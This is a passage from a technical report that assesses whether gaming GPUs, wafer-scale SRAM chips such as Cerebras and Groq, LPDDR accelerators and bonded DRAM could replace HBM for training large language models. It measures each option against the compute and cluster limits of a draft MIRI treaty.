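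A different Tsinghua group combined offloading with a pipeline in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In an ordinary pipeline, each card holds certain layers, so all the cards wait for whichever has the most work. RoundPipe keeps all the weights in the host's memory, so any card can process any layer, and it gives each piece of work to the next card in turn. In the group's simulations, the cards were idle less than 4.5% of the time, compared with up to 30% for earlier methods.

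With RoundPipe, eight 4090 gaming cards ran at 76% or more of the speed of eight A800s using the best earlier software. The 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16, so the 4090s did at least 2.7 times as much training per dollar. RoundPipe also made the A800s up to 1.47 times as fast, so comparing against A800s on earlier software somewhat favours the 4090s. All these tests were of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) within a single server. A 32-billion-parameter model needed about 650 GB of host memory, or 20 bytes per parameter.

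### What still limits gaming cards

Without NVLink, gaming cards exchange data slowly, but software causes part of the slowdown. While preparing the Puro-2B run, Luo and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver, not the hardware, stops the cards from sending data directly to each other over PCIe. With a modified driver, the bandwidth between two 5090s rose from 31.5 to 56 GB/s, and the delay fell from 14.3 to 0.4 microseconds. They also changed a second driver to let cards exchange data directly across servers. This more than doubled the speed at which 24 cards could add up their results, from 8.9 to 19.9 GB/s.

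Their measurements suggest that the 70-billion-parameter example in the section on networks was too optimistic about unmodified cards, because it assumed that each card could send about 38 GB/s through the host's memory. With the standard driver and Nvidia's communication library, eight 5090s adding up results reached only 14.75 GB/s each. At that speed, the tensor traffic in the eight-way layout would take about 5 seconds per step, as long as the arithmetic. Four cards attached to the same CPU reached 46 GB/s with the modified driver and 16 GB/s without it. For the four-way layout and a million-token batch, the total overhead would therefore be about 17% with the modified driver and about 41% without it, compared with the original estimate of 20%. LLMQ's copy-engine method might recover some of that loss without a modified driver.

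The 5090 does arithmetic at half speed when it keeps totals in 32 bits. Luo and colleagues say this limit is also artificial, and Nvidia's workstation cards don't have it. Sun and colleagues suggest that rewriting the multiplication routines could recover some of the lost speed.

Reliability is harder to judge. Gaming cards lack the full memory error correction of data-centre GPUs, so a flipped bit is more likely to corrupt a calculation without anyone noticing. This didn't prevent a run of nearly 18 days on up to 96 cards, but errors would be thousands of times as frequent in a cluster of several hundred thousand cards. Sun and colleagues estimate that a cluster of a thousand 4090s would lose less than 5% of its time to hardware failures. They use the failure rate of a thousand A100s, which together had a failure about every 12 hours, so the estimate assumes that gaming cards are about as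 reliable.

Nvidia's licence terms also restrict the use of gaming cards in data centres. Luo and colleagues say this is why 5090s aren't widely available on public rental markets, and why the group didn't publish details of their second driver change. Cloud companies have to take such terms seriously, but the terms would hardly deter a government prepared to break a treaty.

### Workstation and server cards

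Nvidia also sells GDDR cards for professional use, with more memory and fewer restrictions. The RTX PRO 6000 has three times the memory of a 5090 and does 2.4 times as much arithmetic per second. The figures in this table come from the Puro-2B report.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB GDDR7 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 141 GB HBM |
| Bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
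| 16-bit arithmetic | 210 TFLOP/s | 504 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 419 TFLOP/s | 1,008 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 600 W | 700 W |
| Price per hour | $0.31 (owner's cost) | $1.89 (rental) | $4.00 (rental) |

Two RTX PRO 6000s roughly match the arithmetic throughput of one H200 and draw 1.7 times as much power. Matching the H200 with 5090s takes almost five cards and 3.9 times the power. The RTX PRO 6000 does more arithmetic per second than the 5090 with the same memory bandwidth, so its ridge point is much higher, at about 280 FLOP per byte. That is close to the H100's ridge point, which is low enough for pretraining.

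The extra memory greatly reduces the network problem. In the 70-billion-parameter example, tensor parallelism was necessary only because the cards had just 32 GB of memory. With 96 GB cards, the developer could use a plain pipeline of 40 cards with two layers each. The first card would hold 28 GB of training state and 46 GB of activations, which fits in its memory. There would be no tensor traffic, and with a million tokens per step the idle time would add only about 8%. The 40 cards would also have 1.5 times the peak arithmetic of the 64 gaming cards.

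At the rental prices in the table, however, the RTX PRO 6000 offers only about 8% more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than the H200, so a developer would choose it because HBM was unavailable, not to save money.

Professional cards don't always reach their nominal speed either. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 32-billion-parameter model on four L40S cards at 29% utilisation, processing only 24% more tokens per second than on four 4090s. The L40S has a much higher peak speed, but heat or power limits appear to have kept the cards well below it.

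### How far is this from a frontier run?

Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 30,000 times as much as Puro-2B. Puro-2B may not be the largest training run on GDDR cards, since companies and governments don't publish everything they train. But even an unpublished run with a hundred times Puro-2B's compute would have used only about 1/300 as much as Grok 4.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much closer, at about 60 times Puro-2B's compute. Reaching it at the speed of the 96-card phase would take 1.4 million card-hours, or 600 cards for 100 days, and cost about $450,000 at $0.31 per card-hour. A developer with that much compute would probably train a model of around 90 billion parameters, and training would be slower because each copy has to be spread over dozens of cards. Sun and colleagues measured 61% utilisation with a 34-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the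 slowdown would be tolerable.

Performance with many more cards is harder to predict. When the Puro-2B group went from 24 cards to 96 with the same total batch, each token took 24% more card-time. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues cut the batch for their 13-billion-parameter model to a quarter of its size, each token took about 30% longer. A frontier developer would have to spread the work far more thinly than either group did, and its model would need hundreds of cards just to hold it.

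Small clusters of gaming cards raise a more immediate problem for the MIRI draft. The 24 cards in Puro-2B's first phase had 768 GB of memory and could do about 5,000 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so they would have been below both of the draft's limits for undeclared clusters. The memory limit would allow up to 40 such cards. If each ran for a year at the speed of that first phase, together they would do 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 30 times the level at which the draft would begin monitoring training runs.

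## Can chips built on large on-chip SRAM train large models?

SRAM-based chips can train large models if the chip is very large and the model is stored outside it. The American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer and feeds it weights from ordinary DRAM, so its SRAM doesn't have to hold the model. The best-documented large training run on this hardware used 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. By a rough estimate, the design could handle about a thousand times as much before its link to the outside memory became too slow. Groq's chips, which keep the whole model in SRAM, suit inference but would be poor at training.

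### Cerebras's wafer-sized processor

Chip plants normally cut each wafer into dozens of separate dies. Cerebras instead keeps a square of silicon about 21.5 centimetres on each side in one piece, with wiring that runs across all of it. The resulting processor has hundreds of thousands of small cores, each with its own SRAM. Cerebras sells the second generation of the processor, the WSE-2, in a system called the CS-2, and the third, the WSE-3, in the CS-3.

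| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2.6 trillion | over 4 trillion |
| Cores | 850,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 40 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s |
| Advertised peak, with sparsity | 62.5 PFLOP/s | 125 PFLOP/s |
| Dense 16-bit peak | 7.5 PFLOP/s | not disclosed |

Cerebras's advertised speeds assume that most of a model's weights are zero. Its cores can skip multiplications by zero weights, and the company counts the skipped multiplications as done. *Inside the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Cluster* (Lie, 2023) gives the speed of a cluster of 16 CS-2s as 1,000 PFLOP/s with sparsity and 120 PFLOP/s without. The ratio is 8.3, which corresponds to a model with 88% of its weights at zero. Nvidia's sparse figures are only double its dense ones. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Cerebras has published no dense figure for the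 WSE-3. If the same ratio applies, the chip's dense peak is about 15 PFLOP/s, equivalent to about 15 H100s. An inspector who used the advertised 125 PFLOP/s would count it as 126 H100s.

The SRAM is fast enough that memory bandwidth on the wafer hardly limits performance. A WSE-2 has a ridge point of about 0.4 FLOP per byte, so even normalisation and the other small operations between matrix multiplications can run at close to full speed.

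But the wafer delivers fewer FLOP/s per watt and per unit of die area than leading GPUs, as Gwennap notes in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. Twenty-four A100s, which TSMC makes with the same 7-nanometre process, match the WSE-2's peak dense FLOP/s with less than half the silicon. A CS-2 draws up to 23 kilowatts, while three servers with eight A100s each together draw about 20.

### Weight streaming, step by step

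Holding the training state of a trillion-parameter model in SRAM would take 364 WSE-3s. Cerebras avoids this by keeping the weights and the optimiser's records in a separate group of servers, called MemoryX. Hall, Schreiber and Lie, in *Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems*, the company's own white paper, describe one training step:

1. Each CS-2 receives its own share of the batch and keeps the numbers that represent each token in SRAM.
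2. MemoryX sends out the weights of the first layer as 16-bit numbers. A network called SwarmX copies them to every CS-2.
3. The arrival of a weight triggers the multiplications that use it, and the wafer doesn't store the weight afterwards. The results stay in SRAM as activations, and the next layer's weights follow.
4. After the last layer, MemoryX sends all the weights a second time, in reverse order. The cores combine them with the saved activations to calculate the gradients.
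5. The gradients leave the wafer as 32-bit numbers. SwarmX adds up the gradients from all the systems on the way, so MemoryX receives a single total.
6. CPUs in MemoryX run the optimiser and update the weights.

Each CS-2 runs the whole model on different text, which is pure data parallelism. Dividing the model among processors, the main difficulty with gaming cards, is therefore unnecessary.

None of the supporting hardware needs HBM. Lie describes a MemoryX server as a 32-core CPU with up to 1 TB of DRAM, up to 500 TB of flash storage and 100-gigabit Ethernet links. Hall and colleagues allow 20 bytes per parameter instead of the usual 16, because MemoryX also keeps a compact working copy of the weights. At that rate, the largest configuration they describe, with 2.4 petabytes, could hold 120 trillion parameters.

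SRAM still has to hold the activations. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, saving only the input to each layer takes 1.3 MB per token, so 40 GB of SRAM is enough for about 30,000 tokens. If a developer needs more space, Cerebras's software can move activations to other servers and retrieve them for the backward pass.

The bottleneck is the wafer's connection to the outside. A CS-2 has 1.2 terabits per second of input and output, or 150 GB/s. Its ridge point for that link is 50,000 FLOP per byte, so it needs to process about 50,000 tokens at a time to run at its peak. An RTX 5090 needs about 3,300 tokens when it streams weights over PCIe.

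### What has Cerebras hardware trained?

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 133 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 16 CS-2s |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 13 billion | 257 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 12 CS-2s |
| BTLM-3B | 2.6 billion | 627 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | a cluster of 64 CS-2s |

*Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) gives the Cerebras-GPT figures, and *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) and Lie's slides give those for BTLM. The 13-billion-parameter run used about a third more compute than the Puro-2B run on gaming cards. That is more than twice the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, but only a fortieth of the amount the draft would ban. Developers have also used Condor Galaxy, a family of Cerebras clusters, for the Arabic and English Jais models. The largest one they trained from scratch has 30 billion parameters, and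 they adapted a 70-billion-parameter one from Meta's Llama 2. The actual record for training compute on Cerebras chips is therefore probably higher than the 13-billion-parameter run's total.

Claims about much larger models are based on tests of capacity, not completed training runs. Dey and colleagues tested models beyond GPT-3's 175 billion parameters without changing their software, but didn't train them to completion. In December 2024, Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories announced that they had run training steps for a trillion-parameter model on a single CS-3 with 55 TB of external memory. Running at 40% of an assumed 15 PFLOP/s, one CS-3 would take more than 600 years to train a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter.

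The evidence that clusters scale well is stronger, though it also comes from Cerebras. Dey and colleagues timed 100 training steps for models with 1.3 to 20 billion parameters. Sixteen CS-2s were 14.5 to 15.9 times as fast as one when the batch grew in proportion to the number of systems. With a fixed batch, eight systems trained the 13-billion-parameter model 7.8 times as fast as one. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes linear scaling up to 64 systems on Condor Galaxy 2. Cerebras has advertised near-linear scaling to 192 systems since 2021, but HPCwire's *Wafer Scale to ‘Brain-Scale’* (2021) calls that figure a projection.

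Dey and colleagues don't report what share of the dense peak these runs used. They only compare each run's utilisation with that of a very small model on one system, and the larger models reach 0.92 to 1.05 times as much. Lie's slides allow a rough estimate, because they give the training time for the whole Cerebras-GPT family as "just weeks". At full speed, the 16 systems would take about three days to do the combined arithmetic. If training took two weeks, utilisation was about 22%, although some of the systems may have been idle between runs.

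### How hard is a wafer to program?

Independent researchers have found it very hard to use a wafer's full speed. A core on the WSE-2 has only 48 KB of memory and passes data directly only to its neighbours. Fetching a number from a distant core can take a thousand times as long as reading it locally. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* adds that the hardware can address at most 32 destinations from any one core. Beyond that, software on the cores in between has to relay the data. A programmer has to divide every matrix into hundreds of thousands of small pieces and plan the route of each one.

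*WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an inference program written for the WSE-2 with these limits in mind and compares it with two existing compilers. Ladder treats all memory as equally close, as on a GPU. T10 came from work on chips with many separate memories, but it treats every core as equally far from every other. The new program processed prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model at 27,686 tokens per second, compared with 133 for T10 and 31 for Ladder.

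Even the new program used little of the wafer's compute or memory bandwidth. Reading a prompt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so processing 27,686 tokens per second takes 0.44 PFLOP/s, or 6% of the dense peak. The figure for a 72-billion-parameter model, extrapolated from a few layers, was 8.5%. When generating text, the program produced 2,700 tokens per second with the smaller model, ten times as many as eight A100s. This required reading about 43 TB of weights per second, or 0.2% of the SRAM's advertised bandwidth.

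These percentages probably understate what training can reach. Prompt reading resembles the forward pass of training, but He and colleagues processed one text of 4,096 tokens, while each CS-2 in the 13-billion-parameter run processed about 92,000 tokens per step. With more tokens, each core gets a larger piece of the work and loses less time to communication. Cerebras's engineers also know their hardware better than outsiders, but their software had room to improve too, since He and colleagues' matrix multiplication ran two to three times as fast as Cerebras's default method. A government that built its own wafer-scale processor would have to repeat all this software work.

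### A simulated design with DDR5

*Hecaton* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training processor that would reach a similar size without using a whole wafer. The design places many small dies side by side in one package and connects each to its neighbours. Each die is about 30 mm² and has 16 MB of SRAM. Ordinary DDR5 around the edge of the package holds everything that doesn't fit in the SRAM, and there is no HBM. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the design uses 1,024 dies with 16 GB of SRAM in total.

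Hecaton stores some layers' weights in SRAM and runs many small batches through them before loading the next layers, so it rarely reads weights from DRAM. Activations move to and from DRAM while the dies compute on other data. These transfers should keep up with the computation as models grow. If the number of values representing each token doubles, the design uses four times as many dies. The arithmetic per token also quadruples, so it takes the same time as before. Moving the activations takes the same time too, because they only double in size and the edge of the package, where the memory connects, doubles in length.

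Huang and colleagues simulated the design with DDR4, DDR5 and HBM2. Faster memory stopped helping once reading it took no longer than the work on the dies, and they concluded that common DDR was sufficient, which agrees with the roofline analysis of pretraining. Their main result, a speed-up of up to 5.3 times, compares Hecaton's way of dividing the work with an older method on the same simulated dies, so it doesn't show that the design would beat GPUs. Nobody has built the design, and its 1,024 dies would cover about 31,000 mm², two-thirds the area of a Cerebras wafer.

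### Graphcore and Dojo

Two earlier attempts at training from SRAM did not succeed commercially. Graphcore, a British company, released the second generation of its "intelligence processing unit" (IPU) in 2020, with about 900 MB of SRAM and 250 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Holding 16 TB of training state would take nearly 18,000 of these chips, so Graphcore's machines also had ordinary DRAM, up to 450 GB for every four processors. In 2021 the company entered the machines in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, where they trained image models and BERT, a language model with about 0.3 billion parameters. Graphcore never won many customers from Nvidia, and SoftBank bought it in 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than its investors had put in.

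Tesla designed Dojo to train the software for its cars. Each D1 chip had 440 MB of SRAM and a peak of 362 TFLOP/s, and 25 of them formed a "training tile". The chips had no HBM, but the interface cards at the edges of the tiles did. The full cluster that Tesla described in 2022 would have had 3,000 chips with 1.3 TB of SRAM and 13 TB of HBM. That is about a seventh of the HBM in a group of H100s with the same peak speed. Dojo therefore needed less HBM but still needed some, and an inspector tracking HBM could still have noticed a large Dojo cluster. Tesla disbanded the team in August 2025, and Elon Musk called the second generation "an evolutionary dead end". In January 2026 he said work on a third would start.

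### What do Groq's inference chips lack?

Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM, a peak of 188 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision and no DRAM of its own. Each chip permanently holds a small part of the model's weights. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025. Groq has sold the chip for inference only, and four of its features would cause problems in training.

**Capacity** is a physical limit. A small run would need far more chips to hold the training state than to do the computation, but a frontier run would use so many chips that they would have enough memory in total. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would take about 770,000 Groq chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Together, these chips would have 177 TB of SRAM, while a model with 2 trillion parameters has a training state of 32 TB. But each full copy of that state would be spread across 139,000 chips, so the small memory on each chip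 would cause a far worse networking problem than gaming cards have.

Weight streaming wouldn't solve this on the existing chip. The chip can reach outside memory only through a PCIe link of about 32 GB/s, so it would have to process about 6,000 tokens at a time to run at full speed. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the inputs to a single layer for that many tokens take 98 MB and the 32-bit running totals for the layer's output take another 197 MB, which together exceed the chip's SRAM. A new version with its own DRAM could avoid the problem, but it would no longer be a pure SRAM design.

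**Instruction scheduling** is done in software. Groq's compiler decides in advance exactly when every chip will do each calculation and send each result. Pretraining repeats the same steps on batches of the same size, so it could follow a fixed schedule. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to schedule because the choice of experts depends on the text, but a developer could reserve a fixed number of token slots for each expert and leave some empty. Chip failures are a bigger problem, because thousands of chips following a fixed schedule all have to stop when one breaks.

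**Precision** is a smaller obstacle. The chip multiplies numbers in FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrower range than BF16, and keeps the totals in 32 bits. Dey and colleagues tried both formats and found BF16 more stable, because FP16 can round very small values to zero. Developers can prevent most of this rounding by scaling the numbers up during the backward pass. Meta trained its 175-billion-parameter OPT model in FP16 in 2022.

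**The backward pass** also mainly requires new software. It uses the same kind of matrix multiplication as inference, but it also rearranges matrices and regularly updates weights that an inference program only reads. A state with the chip's design could write that software, but it could not add memory to an existing chip.

### Why SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking

Each new manufacturing process used to make SRAM much smaller and cheaper, but this has nearly stopped. An SRAM cell stores one bit with six transistors, which must be closely matched, or reading the cell could flip its value. Very small transistors differ randomly from one another, so designers can't shrink the cell without making it unreliable. Designers have made other circuits denser by using fewer of the silicon fins that form each transistor, but SRAM cells already use the minimum.

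The table gives approximate cell sizes for TSMC's processes and analysts' rough estimates of wafer prices. The last column is the product of the two, scaled so that the value for 7 nanometres is 1.

| Process | SRAM cell (square micrometres) | Estimated wafer price | Relative cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 0.074 | $4,000 | 1.1 |
| 7 nm | 0.027 | $10,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 nm | 0.021 | $16,000 | 1.2 |
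| 3 nm | 0.021 | $20,000 | 1.6 |
| 2 nm | 0.0175 | $30,000 | 1.9 |

A gigabyte of SRAM has therefore become more expensive since the 7-nanometre process. Including the circuits that surround the cells, it takes up about 250 mm² at 5 nanometres, or $57 worth of silicon before losses to defects. That is several times the estimated price of HBM. A processor also needs room for its cores, and dividing the cost of a whole WSE-3 wafer by its 44 GB of SRAM gives about $360 per gigabyte. Cerebras's products show the slowdown. The 5-nanometre WSE-3 has the same area as the 7-nanometre WSE-2 and over 50% more transistors, but only 10% more SRAM.

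This complicates a treaty, because a country that can't make chips below 7 nanometres gets only about a fifth less SRAM per square millimetre than it would with a 3-nanometre process, though it loses much more arithmetic speed. The WSE-2s that trained all the models in the table above were made on a 7-nanometre process, and Groq's first chip was made on a 14-nanometre one.

### How large a run could Cerebras systems handle?

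At 40% utilisation, 39 CS-2s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 9,600 CS-3s if each has a dense peak of 15 PFLOP/s, and each CS-3 takes a whole logic wafer. At that size, the 150 GB/s link to MemoryX is the harder problem.

Every weight has to enter each wafer twice per training step, and a four-byte gradient for each weight has to leave it. Even with traffic in both directions at once, this takes at least 40 seconds per trillion parameters. Adding systems doesn't shorten this time, because each one receives the entire model. A 2-trillion-parameter model with batches of 44 million tokens would need about 900,000 steps of at least 80 seconds each, or 2.3 years in total.

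Hall and colleagues point out that developers could combine weight streaming with tensor parallelism, so that several wafers share each layer and each receives only part of its weights. But the wafers would have to exchange partial results over the same links. By a rough estimate, splitting each layer across about six wafers works best and cuts the run to around nine months. Larger batches would shorten it further.

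Mixture-of-experts models use the link less efficiently, because all the weights pass through it but each token uses only a small fraction of them. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take at least 73 days, no matter how many CS-2s were used. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 57 days with 2,048 GPUs.

Without tensor parallelism, the largest 100-day training run for a dense model is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would have 500 billion parameters and train on roughly 1,200 CS-2s. This is thirty times the MIRI draft's limit and about a seventeenth of Grok 4's compute. A faster link between CS-2s would allow larger runs, and SRAM doesn't prevent one. An H100 sends 450 GB/s over NVLink, three times as much as a Cerebras wafer sends.

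The draft's cluster definition also fits this hardware badly. Two CS-2s have a dense peak of 15,000 TFLOP/s and 80 GB of SRAM, so they fall below both of the definition's limits unless "accelerator memory" includes the terabytes in MemoryX. In a year at 40% utilisation, they could do 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 19 times the level at which monitoring of training would begin.

Production of these wafers is growing because of inference. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras through 2028 for over $10 billion, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. That would be about 24,000 systems if each draws 23 kilowatts and a quarter of the power goes to cooling and other equipment. A training run like Grok 4's would need fewer than half of these systems for its arithmetic, and a count of HBM stacks would not include any of them.

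## Can LPDDR or DRAM bonded to the processor replace HBM?

On paper, LPDDR, the memory used in phones, could replace HBM in a pretraining chip with little loss of speed. A 2026 design uses it to reach almost the memory bandwidth of an H100, with seven times the capacity. Several companies already make LPDDR accelerators, but mainly for inference, and none appears to have published a large training run on one. DRAM bonded directly to the processor offers far more bandwidth than pretraining needs, but so far too little capacity. It also requires several of the special manufacturing steps used for HBM, while LPDDR requires almost none.

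### How many LPDDR channels can one chip use?

LPDDR connects to a processor through narrow channels. An LPDDR5X channel has 16 data wires and an LPDDR6 channel has 24, according to HotHardware's *Innosilicon First To Ship LPDDR6 Memory IP At Blistering 14.4Gbps Speeds*. At 14.4 gigabits per second per wire, one LPDDR6 channel carries 43 GB/s, so a designer who wants terabytes per second needs dozens of them. In practice, the designer can add channels only until they run out of room along the processor's edge, where the interface circuits usually sit, or space for wires on the circuit board.

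Schilling's *LPDDR6 für KI-Beschleuniger* describes a 2026 system design by Cadence with 36 LPDDR6 interfaces of 48 wires each, or 72 channels. The design has a raw bandwidth of 3.1 TB/s and a capacity of 576 GB. Only 256 of the 288 bits in each LPDDR6 burst are data, so the processor receives about 2.8 TB/s.

| | H100 | Cadence design |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB HBM3 | 576 GB LPDDR6 |
| Data wires | 5,120 | 1,728 |
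| Speed per wire | 5.2 Gb/s | 14.4 Gb/s |
| Bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.1 TB/s (2.8 usable) |
| Chip edge used (rough estimate) | 40 mm or more | 72–108 mm |

The last row rests on two assumptions. The first is that each HBM interface on an H100 is about as wide as the one on Samsung's HBM4 base die, which is more than 8 mm wide according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026). The H100's five stacks would then take up at least 40 mm of edge. The second is that each LPDDR interface takes up 2 to 3 mm, which is a guess based on the layout of large laptop processors. The largest die that a lithography machine can normally print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm and has 118 mm of edge. Thirty-six LPDDR interfaces would use most of that edge and leave little room for the network links that a large training cluster also needs.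 Fitting all the wiring on an ordinary board is another difficulty.

A pretraining chip doesn't need all 36 interfaces. The next table assumes a processor with the H100's arithmetic speed. It also uses the earlier estimate that normalisation and other small operations add 12% to the time for matrix multiplication on an H100.

| LPDDR6 interfaces | Usable bandwidth | Memory | Chip edge | Time added by small operations |
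|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.8 TB/s | 576 GB | 72–108 mm | 15% |
| 18 | 1.4 TB/s | 288 GB | 36–54 mm | 29% |
| 12 | 0.9 TB/s | 192 GB | 24–36 mm | 44% |

Even with 12 interfaces, the chip would pretrain at nearly 80% of the H100's speed. The matrix multiplications would need tiles about 2,150 numbers wide, whose running totals take up 18 MB of on-chip memory, less than the size of the H100's cache. With 18 interfaces, the chip would have as much memory as Nvidia's Rubin and probably use about as much chip edge as an H100 does.

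The large capacity also solves the main problem with gaming cards. The training state of a trillion-parameter model would fit on 28 chips with 576 GB each, compared with 200 H100s or 500 RTX 5090s. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would fit on two or three, so the developer could avoid most of the traffic caused by splitting a model across chips.

Reinforcement learning depends more on bandwidth. Eight chips with the full 36 interfaces would generate text about 18% more slowly than eight H100s working on the same 133 Llama rollouts. But they have room for many more rollouts, and with 500 at once they would match the H100s' 6,200 tokens per second. Each rollout would then take almost four times as long. Eight chips with 18 interfaces would reach only half that speed. If generation takes 40% of the chip-time on H100s, as in the earlier example, a whole training run would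 take about 50% longer on the 18-interface chips and hardly any longer on the 36-interface ones.

Phone memory, like the memory on gaming cards, also has weaker error protection than server memory. Cadence acknowledges that data-centre operators have had to choose between the efficiency of LPDDR5X and the reliability of DDR5. It now sells an LPDDR5X interface with error correction developed by Microsoft, the product's first customer, and claims the interface protects data about as well as DDR5.

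### Which accelerators already use LPDDR?

| Chip | Memory | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Crescent Island | 160 GB LPDDR5X, as first announced | inference |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR per card | inference |
| Meta MTIA, 2024 version | 128 GB LPDDR5 | running recommendation models |
| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | up to 96 GB LPDDR4X | inference |
| Tesla AI5 | LPDDR5X, according to press reports | cars and robots, possibly training |

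Intel and Qualcomm announced their chips in October 2025. Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026, and Qualcomm planned to start selling the AI200 that year. Tesla's AI5 is the only chip in the table whose maker has suggested using it for training. When Tesla gave up the second generation of Dojo in 2025, Elon Musk said that the AI5 and its successors would be "at least pretty good for training". Apparently, no one has published results from training a large language model on any of these chips.

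The makers sell these chips for inference, but LPDDR may still be suitable for training. Pretraining needs less bandwidth than decode, so if anything it suits LPDDR better. Inference customers often want to fit a large model on a few cheap cards, and LPDDR's capacity allows that. Companies that train large models also want fast links between chips and mature training software, which most of these products lack.

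Meta's chip, for example, does 177 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, slightly more than an RTX 4090, and has 205 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Its ridge point is therefore about 865 FLOP per byte, which is high but manageable for pretraining, especially because the chip has 256 MB of SRAM. The training state of a trillion-parameter model would fit on 125 of these chips. But each chip's PCIe link carries only about 32 GB/s, half as much as an RTX 5090's. Meta used HBM instead in the MTIA 300, which it built to train recommendation models.

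Some companies are trying to get more bandwidth from similar memory. In June 2026, Qualcomm presented HBC, a design that places computing circuits close to the memory, for its planned AI250 and AI350 accelerators. The company claims six times HBM's bandwidth per watt (Shilov, 2026, *Qualcomm reveals HBC near-memory AI architecture, AI250 and AI350 accelerators*). Samsung has put computing circuits inside LPDDR5X and claims that this makes inference three times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. Both designs mainly help decode.

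Other designers expect to keep HBM and add LPDDR for extra capacity. ServeTheHome reported that Intel has shown a possible future accelerator with both. A developer who can get HBM has reason to want this combination, because LPDDR alone uses so much of the chip's edge. But in 2026 AMD decided to drop HBM altogether from one of its Versal chips and use LPDDR5X instead, according to Electronic Design's *AMD Moves from HBM to LPDDR5X with New Memory-on-Package SoC* (2026). This is weak evidence about training, because Versal chips are reprogrammable chips for uses such as communications and defence.

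A country without access to Western chip designs could also follow this route. The Chinese firm Innosilicon has begun licensing an LPDDR6 interface that runs at 14.4 gigabits per second per wire, the same speed as Cadence's. HotHardware expects the interface to let Chinese companies plan LPDDR6 chips for 2027 or 2028. They would still need the memory itself, but China's CXMT already produces LPDDR5X.

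### What bonding adds

HBM sits next to the processor, so all its data must cross the processor's edge. If a manufacturer instead bonds the DRAM to the processor's face, thousands of short vertical connections can use the whole area. *DeepStack* (2026), a study of such chips for inference, reports that this also removes most of the interface circuits, which take up tens of square millimetres in an ordinary HBM design.

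The American company d-Matrix presented the best-documented example, Raptor, at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. A processor die made by TSMC sits on top of a custom DRAM die, with connections 36 microns apart. Tom's Hardware reports that each card has 100 TB/s of bandwidth, about 30 times as much as an H100, but only 32 GB of memory. Moving one bit between the two dies takes 0.37 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with about 2.4 for HBM4. At full bandwidth, the connection therefore draws 296 watts, while HBM4 would need about 1,900 watts to move data at the same rate.

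Sudeep Bhoja, d-Matrix's chief technology officer, said that engineers had measured the 0.37 picojoules on working silicon. But every performance figure in the presentation, including 988 tokens per second per user on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, is a company projection. Independent testers have not measured Raptor, and d-Matrix does not expect to launch it until 2027.

Most of Raptor's bandwidth would go unused in pretraining, and its limited memory capacity is an obstacle. Training a trillion-parameter model would take at least 500 cards, the same number as with RTX 5090s. A full rack of 72 cards has 2.3 TB of memory, enough for the training state of a 144-billion-parameter model but not for any activations. HotHardware also judges the chips unsuitable for training enormous frontier models.

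The capacity is small because the available area is limited. Raptor's DRAM stores 11.4 MB per square millimetre, about half as much as a layer of HBM4, so a single layer under the largest printable die would hold about 10 GB. Bhoja said a more advanced DRAM process could bring the density almost up to HBM4's, which would raise the capacity to about 20 GB. More layers would also add capacity. HotHardware describes Raptor as having up to four, but Bhoja said the company was still trying to get a single layer to work, so the current design almost certainly has one.

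Heat makes extra layers difficult, and training would make the problem worse. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away faster when the chip is hot. At Raptor's design temperature of 105 °C, the memory has to refresh its data every 4 milliseconds instead of every 32. The engineers limited the bandwidth lost to refreshing to 1.4% by dividing the memory into small banks. They designed the chip for about 0.5 watts of heat per square millimetre, whereas an H100 running at full power probably produces 0.7 or more. Pretraining also keeps a processor's arithmetic units busy for months.

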